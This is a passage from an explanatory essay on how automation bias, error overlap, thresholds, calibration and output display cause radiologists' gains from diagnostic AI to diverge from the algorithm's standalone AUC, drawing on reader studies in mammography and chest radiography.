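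Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the division that minimizes errors would also save $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

Hospitals could not easily adopt this scheme as it stands. The calculation treats one abnormality at a time, but an X-ray can show several, and a radiologist who has to check the image for one will see the others too. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they received only the cases that were difficult for the algorithm. The percentages apply to one algorithm and to radiologists with little experience of it, so a better algorithm or better-trained readers would change them.

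Under such a division of labour, the algorithm's standalone performance would matter directly, because the algorithm would decide some cases itself. But its overall AUC would not be enough to determine which cases should go to the algorithm and which to the radiologist. That depends on how often each of them is wrong at each level of the algorithm's score.

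## What wrong outputs do to readers

Some of any algorithm's errors fall on cases that the reader would have got right alone. The harm depends on how often readers then give up the right answer, and standalone AUC does not measure this.

### Good switches and bad switches

Suppose the reader and the algorithm each answer yes or no, and the algorithm's output changes the reader's answer only when the two disagree. The reader can then gain only on cases where the algorithm alone is right, and lose only on cases where the reader alone is right. So

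gain in accuracy = (share of cases where only the algorithm is right × rate of switching to its answer) − (share of cases where only the reader is right × rate of switching away from the right answer).

A switch here means that the assisted answer differs from the one the reader would have given unaided. The reader need not notice it.

Take 1,000 cases. The reader is right on 800, the algorithm on 850 and both on 720. That leaves 130 cases where only the algorithm is right, 80 where only the reader is right, and 70 where both are wrong. Two readers with these figures could end up in very different places:

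| | Switches to the right answer | Switches away from it | Cases gained | Cases lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 50% | 20% | 65 | 16 | +49 |
| Reader 2 | 30% | 60% | 39 | 48 | −9 |

The algorithm's accuracy and the error overlap are the same in both rows, but one reader improves from 80% to 84.9% and the other falls to 79.1%.

If a reader switches to the algorithm's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, the gain is the switching rate times the difference in accuracy between algorithm and reader. Here the algorithm gets 50 more cases right, so a reader who switches half the time gains 25. Standalone accuracy would forecast gains well if all readers behaved like this and switched at the same rate. But the rate can change with the algorithm, as it did in the Seoul experiment, and readers differ in how well they spot the algorithm's errors.

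The identity gives the change in sensitivity when applied to diseased patients alone, and the change in specificity when applied to healthy patients. Keeping the two separate is usually better, because a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm.

### Experiments with planted errors

An accurate algorithm produces few errors to study, so several researchers have made up wrong outputs or picked cases where a real algorithm fails.

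Between 2020 and 2022, six radiologists in Rhode Island read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image and heard the experimenter read it aloud. They believed an AI program had produced these results, but the researchers had chosen them all. The researchers gave 78 patients the correct label, but labeled four patients with cancer "Normal" and eight healthy patients "Abnormal", which gives an AUC of 0.87.

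The researchers also varied the conditions. They told the radiologists either that the results would stay in the patient's file or that they would be deleted, and in the last session they drew a box around the suspicious area on images labelled abnormal. One radiologist did not fully believe the cover story, so the results cover five. On the 12 cases with wrong results, they made these errors:

| Condition | Cancers missed (4 cases) | False alarms (8 cases) |
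|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the result stayed on file and there was no box, the radiologists lost a net 31% or so of their right answers on the four cancers the AI missed and about 71% on the eight healthy patients it wrongly flagged. Together, these losses came to about four of the 90 cases per radiologist. The correct results made the radiologists more accurate on the other cases, so their overall accuracy may still have improved.

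Keeping the result on file led to more false alarms than deleting it (p = 0.03), perhaps because agreeing with a recorded result feels safer in case of a lawsuit. The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes (p = 0.04), even though the four cancers they missed were labelled "Normal" and so had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes on the abnormal images left radiologists with more energy to search the others. But the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists may have got better at reading these 90 images. Each figure for missed cancers is also based on only 20 readings. If the differences are real, they occurred even though the outputs, and therefore the standalone AUC, were the same.

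Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found an apparently much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
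|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study had no unaided session, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The study therefore also doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

We can at least compare the radiologists with the sham system, which was right on 70% of the 40 mammograms. If we weight the two columns to match, the least experienced radiologists were right on about 62%, the middle group on 64% and the most experienced on 71%. The first two groups would have been right more often if they had copied every suggestion. They followed the system too often when it was wrong, and still disagreed with it in about a fifth of the cases where it was right.

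AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar, later experiment by a team led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with a real algorithm's suggested categories, and then with added heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the algorithm. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category. The radiologists followed a wrong suggestion 36.1% of the time when they saw it before making their own reading. When they saw it afterward, they abandoned a correct rating for the wrong suggestion in 33.9% of the altered cases.

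Heatmaps cut these figures to 17.8% and 17.2%. As in Rhode Island, though, the radiologists saw the most helpful display last, after reading the same mammograms twice.

Wrong outputs misled experienced readers somewhat less than inexperienced ones in both mammography experiments. Experience made a bigger difference in the aneurysm study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which included scans with false marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings of these scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the marks.

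### When a real algorithm misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real errors made by a commercial mammography tool, but chose cases so that errors would be common. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 and marked something harmless in another 14.

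The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the 14 cancers that the tool missed. Most of these cancers were visible to most readers, who overlooked or dismissed them when the tool did not mark them.

The false marks had the opposite effect from the one in Rhode Island. Among healthy women whose mammograms had a false mark, readers' specificity rose from 21% when they worked alone to 39% with assistance. These mammograms evidently looked suspicious even without the marks, since readers working alone wrongly recalled most of the women.

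The form of the output may explain the difference. The Rhode Island radiologists had to overrule the word "Abnormal", whereas the mammography tool marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 and displayed the score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows the mammogram of a healthy woman on which the tool made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with AI. A score of 35 could well reassure a reader who was already worried. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the assisted session came second, but it should not have made the same readers miss more cancers.

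Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should set thresholds to avoid missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

### Failing to look and being talked out of it

A reader may fail to report a cancer that the algorithm missed, either because they search the unmarked area less carefully and never notice it, or because they notice it but take the lack of a mark as evidence that it is harmless.

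Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, explain how marks could affect the search. A bright box draws the eye almost automatically, so people search that area first. If they find nothing, they move to the next most conspicuous place, and continue until they find a target or decide they have looked enough. Time and attention spent on a misplaced box may leave less for the rest of the image. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that people remember poorly where they have looked and rarely search everywhere, so a reader who stops too soon may not realize that part of the image went unexamined.

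Kunar and Watson tested this on students and other volunteers with no medical training, who learned to spot a few examples of cancers pasted into normal mammograms. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a red box around it, 20% had a box somewhere else, and 20% had no box. In the first experiment, participants missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place and the most when it was in the wrong place.

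In the same experiment, wrong outputs also did harm after the search, because participants who had noticed a cancer were more likely to call it benign if the box was somewhere else. They seem to have treated the absence of a box around the cancer as evidence that it was benign.

Persuasion must explain much of the effect in the Milan experiment. Radiologists who had a chance to search the image and record their own rating before seeing a wrong suggestion still gave up correct ratings about as often as other radiologists followed a wrong suggestion shown at the start. But a suggestion that is off by one category mainly concerns how bad a lesion looks, so the experiment was not well suited to detecting failures of search.

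In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents who changed a rating after seeing AI output gave two main reasons about equally often: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, they mostly cited trust in the AI. But people can't always say why they changed their minds, and if they stopped searching before they noticed a cancer, they can't report that they missed it.

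Eye tracking can help distinguish failures of search from failures of judgement. If a reader's gaze never came near a missed cancer, the search failed. If the reader looked straight at it for several seconds and still called the mammogram normal, the judgement probably failed. A brief glance is ambiguous, because people can look at something without recognizing it.

Taib and colleagues found that readers paused on the image slightly less often when the tool had missed a cancer (0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without AI). Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers saw changes in eye movements only when the tool was wrong, and that they attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort.

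This difference seems too small to explain the result by itself. Over a 25-second reading it is less than one fixation, while sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points. The lost fixation would have to be the one on the cancer remarkably often. Readers more likely looked in different places, or saw the cancers and dismissed them, but an average fixation rate for the whole image cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

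Readers can search less of an image and still read it more accurately. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, without planting errors. With AI, the radiologists fixated on 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1% and spent 5.4 seconds on the lesion area instead of 4.4. Their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Concentrating on marked areas helps when the marks are in the right places, but it could make readers miss a cancer elsewhere.

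The distinction matters for prevention. Kunar and Watson cite an earlier experiment in which people missed fewer cancers if the marks appeared only after they had examined the image. Delaying the marks protects the first search, but the Milan results show that it does not stop radiologists from abandoning what they found when the AI disagrees.

### How much planted errors exaggerate the harm

Experiments with planted errors are designed to measure how often readers switch away from the right answer. They are a poor guide to the other quantity in that half of the identity, the share of cases where only the reader is right, because the researchers choose that share. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures from Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice for similar reasons.

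In the mammography test set that Taib and colleagues used, the tool missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%). A 32-point loss of sensitivity on those cancers lowers readers' overall sensitivity by about 11 points, so the tool would have to raise sensitivity on the other cancers by about 17 points to break even. If the tool missed only 10% of cancers and readers reacted in the same way, the overall loss would be about 3 points, and a gain of under 4 points on the other cancers would offset it.

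Planted errors may also fall on cases unlike the ones real algorithms get wrong. The Rhode Island radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers when they worked alone, so nearly every wrong "Normal" could turn a correct reading into a miss. Real algorithms tend to fail on harder cases, which readers are more likely to get wrong on their own. The Rhode Island researchers argue that using obvious cancers made the harm look smaller, because radiologists are harder to mislead about them. Harder cases probably raise the share of right answers that readers abandon, while reducing the number of right answers they start with.

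Studies of this kind can also count errors that the algorithm did not cause. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with radiology residents, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches a wrong suggestion. Some of those residents might have given the same wrong answer unaided.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, avoided this problem by having the same people work with and without AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing, as the true value. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, the algorithm was wrong and so was an expert who had been right without it. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6%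 to 11%.

That 7% is the whole loss term of the identity, not the rate at which experts gave up right answers. If the experts alone had been right in a fifth of the cases, for example, they would have given up 35% of their right answers. On average, the experts' estimates were still closer to the truth with AI than without it. The algorithm's errors were genuine but not rare. It was inaccurate on about half of the images, many of which came from sources it had not been trained on.

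The closest thing to a full accounting with real errors in radiology comes from Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Three radiologists double-read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and discussed any that either reader had flagged. They did this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool:

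| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer (379) | 307 | 284 | −23 |
| Healthy women (379) | 255 | 326 | +71 |
| All | 562 | 610 | +48 |

The net change of −23 comes from 16 cancers gained and 39 lost. The tool had missed 118 cancers in total. If all 39 lost cancers were among those 118, the team missed at least a third of the cancers that only the radiologists had found.

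Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points, but the radiologists missed more cancers. The tool's threshold suited ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, so it flagged far fewer women than the radiologists did, and they moved towards its stricter standard for flagging.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that radiologists more often made wrong changes from positive to negative when the signs of cancer were subtle. Their figures support this only in part, because the radiologists were more willing to drop subtle findings but were usually right to do so. The first reader dropped 29 of 100 examinations with architectural distortion, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape, and 8 of 100 with calcifications. Of these women, 23 of the 29 with distortions and 3 of the 8 with calcifications were healthy, so the reader wrongly dropped about the same number of cancers in each group (6 and 5).

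### Whether readers can learn when to doubt the algorithm

Readers who know how a tool tends to fail can ignore it in those cases and follow it in others. Sossavi and colleagues found some sign of this among second readers who had read a one-page summary of an algorithm's performance and common failures before the study. These readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first reading when it came from the algorithm as when it came from a radiologist. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. The second readers rejected 63% of the algorithm's false marks on large, harmless calcifications, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

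Readers have a harder time learning from the algorithm's missed cancers than from its false marks, which are far more frequent and can often be recognized on the spot. If six women in every 1,000 screened have cancer and the algorithm misses 15% of those cancers, a reader would encounter a miss about once in every 1,100 examinations. A reader who also missed the cancer might not hear about it until much later, if at all.

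General warnings had mixed results in Kunar and Watson's experiments. Telling participants that incorrect marks could make them miss a cancer had no measurable effect. Telling them that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored reduced both false alarms and missed cancers when half of the images contained a cancer. When only 10% of the images did, which is closer to the rate in screening but still far above it, the same warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers.

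A more precise warning would identify which outputs to doubt. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports early results for a system that labels each AI prediction on a mammogram as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain. The system suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. Mean sensitivity was 95% with these labels, 73.3% with ordinary AI output and 61.7% without AI. Differences in specificity and overall AUC were not statistically significant. The researchers say larger reader studies are needed.

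Readers' knowledge of a tool can also go out of date. In an editorial quoted in Hall's article on Taib and colleagues' study, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an algorithm performing well may not notice when its performance changes because of an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its algorithm on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

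## What AUC leaves out: threshold, calibration and the form of the output

An algorithm's AUC is calculated from the scores it gives all the cases, but a radiologist sees only what the software displays. Chest X-ray software typically shows a confidence score and either a heat map or an outline around the suspicious area, according to *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (2023). Developers can change any part of this display without changing the AUC.

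### The same ranking with different probabilities

Take the seven patients whose scores gave an AUC of 0.83, and squeeze every score into the range from 0.45 to 0.55 by dividing it by ten and adding 0.45:

| | Original scores | Squeezed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.49 |
| Healthy | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.47, 0.46 |

The order of the patients is the same, so the AUC is still 0.83. But the reader now sees 54% for the most suspicious patient and 46% for the least suspicious, which gives little reason to treat them differently. A reader who took the percentages literally would order more tests for all seven patients.

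Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its estimates help surgeons choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Experts often recommend the extensive operation when the probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that treats a malignant tumour. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but none would reach 10%, so no woman would get the extensive operation. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because AUC ignores how harmful each kind of error is.

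A perfect user who knew how the programmer had changed the scores could change them back. Poor calibration therefore doesn't reduce an algorithm's marginal value, but it makes misuse more likely. Real readers have to learn from experience what a score means, and this is harder if the meaning keeps changing.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found that it changed with the scanner. They ran one commercial algorithm, which scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme:

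| Scanner | Median score, all women | Median score, cancers found at screening | Flagged at a threshold of 23 | Sensitivity at 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 75 | 23.5% | 90.5% |
| GE | 8 | 74 | 22.7% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 28 | 5.0% | 65.7% |

A score of 15 is ordinary on the Siemens scanner, where the middle half of women scored between 4 and 21. On the Philips scanner, three quarters of women scored 6 or less, so 15 is unusually high. The difference in average scores remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women.

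Giving each scanner its own threshold (37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips) cut the share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the algorithm flagged two more of the cancers found at screening. The researchers chose these thresholds on the same mammograms they tested them on, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. Even with a separate threshold, the algorithm's sensitivity on Philips images was only 77.1%, so it may also rank those images less well. But the shift in scores alone would not change an AUC calculated separately for each scanner.

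### One point on the curve

Two algorithms can have the same AUC and still find very different numbers of cancers at the threshold a clinic uses. Suppose both have an AUC of 0.85. The first fits the equal-spread normal model, with a d' of 1.47. The second gives some cancers extremely high scores and others quite low ones, so the standard deviation of its scores is twice as large in diseased patients as in healthy ones. To reach an AUC of 0.85, its two averages must be 2.32 healthy standard deviations apart. The sensitivities are then:

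| Specificity | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 43% | 63% |
| 80% | 73% | 77% |
| 60% | 89% | 85% |
| 40% | 96% | 90% |

The two ROC curves cross at a specificity of about 73%. A screening tool might well run at 95% specificity, because most of the people screened are healthy. At that specificity, if 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, both algorithms would flag 497 healthy women, but the first would flag 26 of the cancers and the second 38. The first would be better for clearing obviously healthy women, which requires a very high sensitivity.

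If the software shows only marks, the reader gets one point on the curve and loses the rest of the ranking. The AUC of a yes-or-no output is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. At 95% specificity, this average is 0.69 for the first algorithm and 0.79 for the second, although both have an AUC of 0.85 on their full scores.

Some researchers try to fix this with a partial AUC, which covers only the part of the curve where sensitivity or specificity is tolerable. Van Calster and colleagues object that a fixed cutoff has no sound basis, because the lowest tolerable specificity depends on how common the disease is and how much sensitivity the clinic gets in return. A simpler option for forecasting reader gain is to report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the product uses.

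Published figures often use other thresholds. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled nine studies and found an average sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. Four of the studies used the threshold recommended by the vendor or built into the model. Three matched the algorithm's specificity to that of a human reader, and two chose whichever threshold did best on the test data, which makes an algorithm look better than it is.

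### Changing the threshold for the same readers

Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, showed six radiologists the output of one algorithm at two thresholds. The radiologists read 375 chest radiographs unaided and then with the output at one threshold. After a month they did the same with the other threshold. These are the results for nodules, masses and other opacities in the lungs:

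| | Low threshold: sensitivity | Low threshold: specificity | High threshold: sensitivity | High threshold: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 97.1% | 39.0% | 92.8% | 54.7% |
| Unaided readers, same session | 88.7% | 54.8% | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| Assisted readers | 92.0% | 52.3% | 91.1% | 57.3% |

Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the high threshold gave readers better specificity (57.3%, compared with 52.3% for the low threshold) without a significant loss of sensitivity. But most of the difference in specificity existed before the readers saw any output. Compared with unaided readings in the same session, specificity fell by 2.5 points with the low threshold and 1.8 with the high one, and sensitivity rose by 3.2 points with both.

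So the threshold made little difference to these readers, although it changed the algorithm's own specificity by 16 points. One likely reason is that the software coloured its marks by confidence, from blue for low to red for high. The low threshold mainly added low-confidence marks, which the readers could recognize and discount.

Users who see only a yes or a no can't do this. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested a yes-or-no output on 58 users of Stall Catchers, a website where volunteers watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. The volunteers judged 40 videos alone, practised with a simulated AI on another 40, and then judged a final 40 with its help. Half of the videos in each set showed a stall.

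The AI was right on 75% of the videos for everyone, but Inkpen and colleagues gave different users different versions. One was equally good at both kinds of video. Another rarely raised a false alarm but missed many stalls, and a third caught nearly every stall but raised many false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity averaged 75% in each version, so all three had an AUC of 0.75:

| Version of the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy of all users, alone → assisted | Accuracy of middle group, alone → assisted |
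|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% → 72% | 66% → 70% |
| Few false alarms | 55% | 95% | 66% → 72% | 68% → 72% |
| Few missed stalls | 95% | 55% | 68% → 77% | 70% → 80% |

On their own, the users recognized 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls. The version that rarely missed a stall could therefore help them with the vessels they found harder. Its typical mistake was to call a flowing vessel stalled, and users were fairly good at spotting that mistake. They accepted about a third of its wrong answers, compared with about half for the version with few false alarms.

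Across all users, the differences between versions could be due to chance. The evidence for tuning comes from the 33 users with middling accuracy, who improved significantly only with the version that rarely missed stalls. Just eight of them used that version, and a significant gain with one version does not prove that it helped more than the others. The 16 weakest users improved with every version, from 51% to 67% on average, and the nine strongest stayed at 88%.

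If the result holds up, the best threshold depends on the errors readers make alone. An algorithm for radiologists who miss many cancers but rarely raise false alarms should have a low threshold, so that it flags more cases. Readers can also miss cancers they would have found alone when the algorithm doesn't mark them, which is another reason for a low threshold. Users don't seem to need to understand the tuning to benefit from it. After the final session, most thought the AI made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of video, whichever version they had.

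### Whether the mark is in the right place

A whole-image AUC credits an algorithm for giving a diseased patient a high score even if the algorithm reacted to a harmless shadow in the other lung. Tomiyama and colleagues measured sensitivity with and without requiring a mark in the correct part of the correct lung. At the high threshold, their algorithm flagged 129 of the 139 patients with lung opacities (92.8%), but it marked the correct location in only 113 (81.3%). At the low threshold, the location requirement reduced sensitivity from 97.1% to 92.1%.

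In some of the 16 lost detections, the mark may have been only slightly off, because the researchers divided each lung into three zones and an opacity can lie on a boundary. A radiologist would easily find an opacity just outside the marked zone. But a mark in the wrong lung could lead the reader to look in the wrong place, dismiss the mark as a false alarm and call the patient healthy. The algorithm would still get full credit for that case in the AUC, even though its mark misled the reader.

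Measures that credit a finding only if its location is correct, such as the area under the free-response ROC curve in the Seoul experiment, avoid this problem. They matter most for small abnormalities that are hard to find. For fluid around the lungs, requiring the correct location lowered the algorithm's sensitivity by only 2.5 points.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

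Readers need to know when to believe an algorithm, and a confidence score can help if it is higher when the algorithm is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested how much this matters. In the study, 110 people each completed 100 trials, watching a three-second animation of falling dots in four colours and picking the most common colour. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could change their answer before learning the correct one.

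Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs. Four had the same accuracy, 0.66, but differed in how informative their confidence was. Li and Steyvers measured this with an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

The confidence AUC differs from the diagnostic AUC, which compares diseased patients with healthy ones. Suppose that, for each of the seven patients, the algorithm's answer is "diseased" if the score is above 0.5 and "healthy" otherwise. Its confidence is the score for a "diseased" answer and 1 minus the score for a "healthy" one. The five correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer has the higher confidence in seven of the ten pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and two pairs are tied. Counting each tie as half gives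 a confidence AUC of 0.80, while the diagnostic AUC is 0.83. Unlike the diagnostic AUC, the confidence AUC can change with the threshold, because the threshold determines which answers are wrong.

The last column of the table below gives a benchmark calculated from Li and Steyvers' formula. It assumes a user who is right 55% of the time alone, as the participants were on average, and who is equally sure of every answer. This user takes the AI's answer whenever its confidence makes it more likely to be right than their own:

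| AI accuracy | Confidence AUC | Participants alone | Participants with AI | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Participants' accuracy with the AI rose steadily with the confidence AUC. They did about as well as if they had copied all its answers when its confidence was uninformative. When it was almost perfectly informative, they gained 25 percentage points and easily beat the AI. The fifth AI was no more accurate than the participants themselves, but it helped them more than the three more accurate AIs with less informative confidence.

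The calculation behind the benchmark is simple. If the AI is right with probability θ and the user with probability c, the final accuracy is

θ × P(user accepts the AI's answer, given that it is right) + c × P(user keeps their own answer).

More informative confidence raises the first probability and lets the user keep their own answer mostly when the AI is wrong. The formula assumes that the user's own answers are equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. This is optimistic for radiology, where the images an algorithm gets wrong tend to be hard for readers too.

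People came much closer to the benchmark in this experiment than Bartlett and McCarley's participants did to theirs. One possible reason is that an AI with a confidence AUC of 0.99 is almost always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which helps users see which answers to ignore. Real algorithms rarely have such informative confidence, and their accuracy and confidence AUC often improve together. Across 102 versions of language models on one reading test, Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between the two. The experiment shows that confidence can matter more than accuracy, but a more accurate product will often have more informative confidence too.

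### The most accurate classifier as a teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, study a user who either accepts the classifier's answer without checking it or ignores it and solves the case alone. Solving a case costs effort, λ, and a wrong decision costs β. The team's utility for each case is:

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
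| User accepts the answer | 1 | −β |
| User solves the case | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let h be the classifier's confidence, which the user trusts, and a the user's own accuracy. Accepting is worth h − (1 − h)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. The user should therefore accept when

h ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

For a user who is always right (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, this means accepting answers with a confidence of at least 75%.

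Suppose such a user has 100 cases and a choice of two classifiers:

- The first is confident about 40 cases and right on all of them. It is 70% sure about the other 60 and right on 42, for an accuracy of 82%. The user accepts 40 answers and solves 60 cases, so the total utility is 40 × 1 + 60 × 0.5 = 70.
- The second is confident about 60 cases and right on all of them. On the other 40 it only guesses and is right on 20, for an accuracy of 80%. The total utility is 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.5 = 80.

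The less accurate classifier helps the user more because its extra errors fall on cases that the user solves alone anyway. AUC has the same weakness as accuracy here, because ranking the uncertain cases well raises AUC even if the user ignores the classifier on all of them.

Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers to maximize the team's expected utility rather than the classifiers' accuracy. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones: two on consumer credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. On one artificial dataset, this training lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by 16.5 points but raised the team's expected utility from 0.52 to 0.63.

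The results on real data were much weaker. On one of the credit datasets, the new classifier raised expected utility from 0.487 to 0.5 only by learning to be uncertain about every case, which left them all to the user. Expected utility depends on the classifier's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right. When the researchers counted only the payoffs from right and wrong decisions, the classifiers trained for teamwork did worse on all four real datasets.

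The users were simulated too, and they followed the rule perfectly. Bansal and colleagues therefore show that the most accurate classifier can be a worse teammate, but their experiments do not suggest that this is common. Their model also fits radiology only partly. A radiologist usually has to look at every image, so a confident algorithm saves less effort than they assume, unless the hospital lets it clear some patients without a radiologist.

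### How the software displays its answer

In the Seoul experiment with language models, readers handled suggestions better when the model was more confident. However, the best-known radiology test of displaying the software's confidence is evidence against always doing so.

Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, had ten radiologists look for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest radiographs. Each radiologist read them without AI and with three displays of AI output, four weeks apart:

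| Display | Readers' AUC | p-value against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text only | 0.87 | below 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and marks on the image | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Only the plainest display helped the radiologists, but eight of the ten preferred the one with the most information, so a hospital that relied on its radiologists' preferences would probably have chosen a display that didn't help them.

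It is less clear that the confidence score did harm. The text-only display raised the average AUC by 0.05, and adding a score put it 0.05 below the unaided level, but only the gain was statistically significant. The readings with a score must have varied much more between readers or cases, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Still, a developer who tested only one of these displays could have reported a clear gain or none, depending on which one.

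RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a larger experiment on explanations. In it, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The advice came with either a local explanation, which was a box around the abnormality, or a global one, which showed similar images from earlier patients.

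| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Weighted by how often the AI was right, these figures give an overall accuracy of 75.5% with local explanations and 70.5% with global ones, so the type of explanation alone made a difference of about five points. The small difference in the second row could be chance. If it is real, local explanations would still be better for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time.

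The boxes also made physicians accept or reject advice faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. Chien-Ming Huang, one of the study's senior authors, warns that this could encourage overreliance. But a box also shows the physician where to look, so some of its advantage may come from this information and not from greater trust.

Explanations don't reliably help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured their effect on clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

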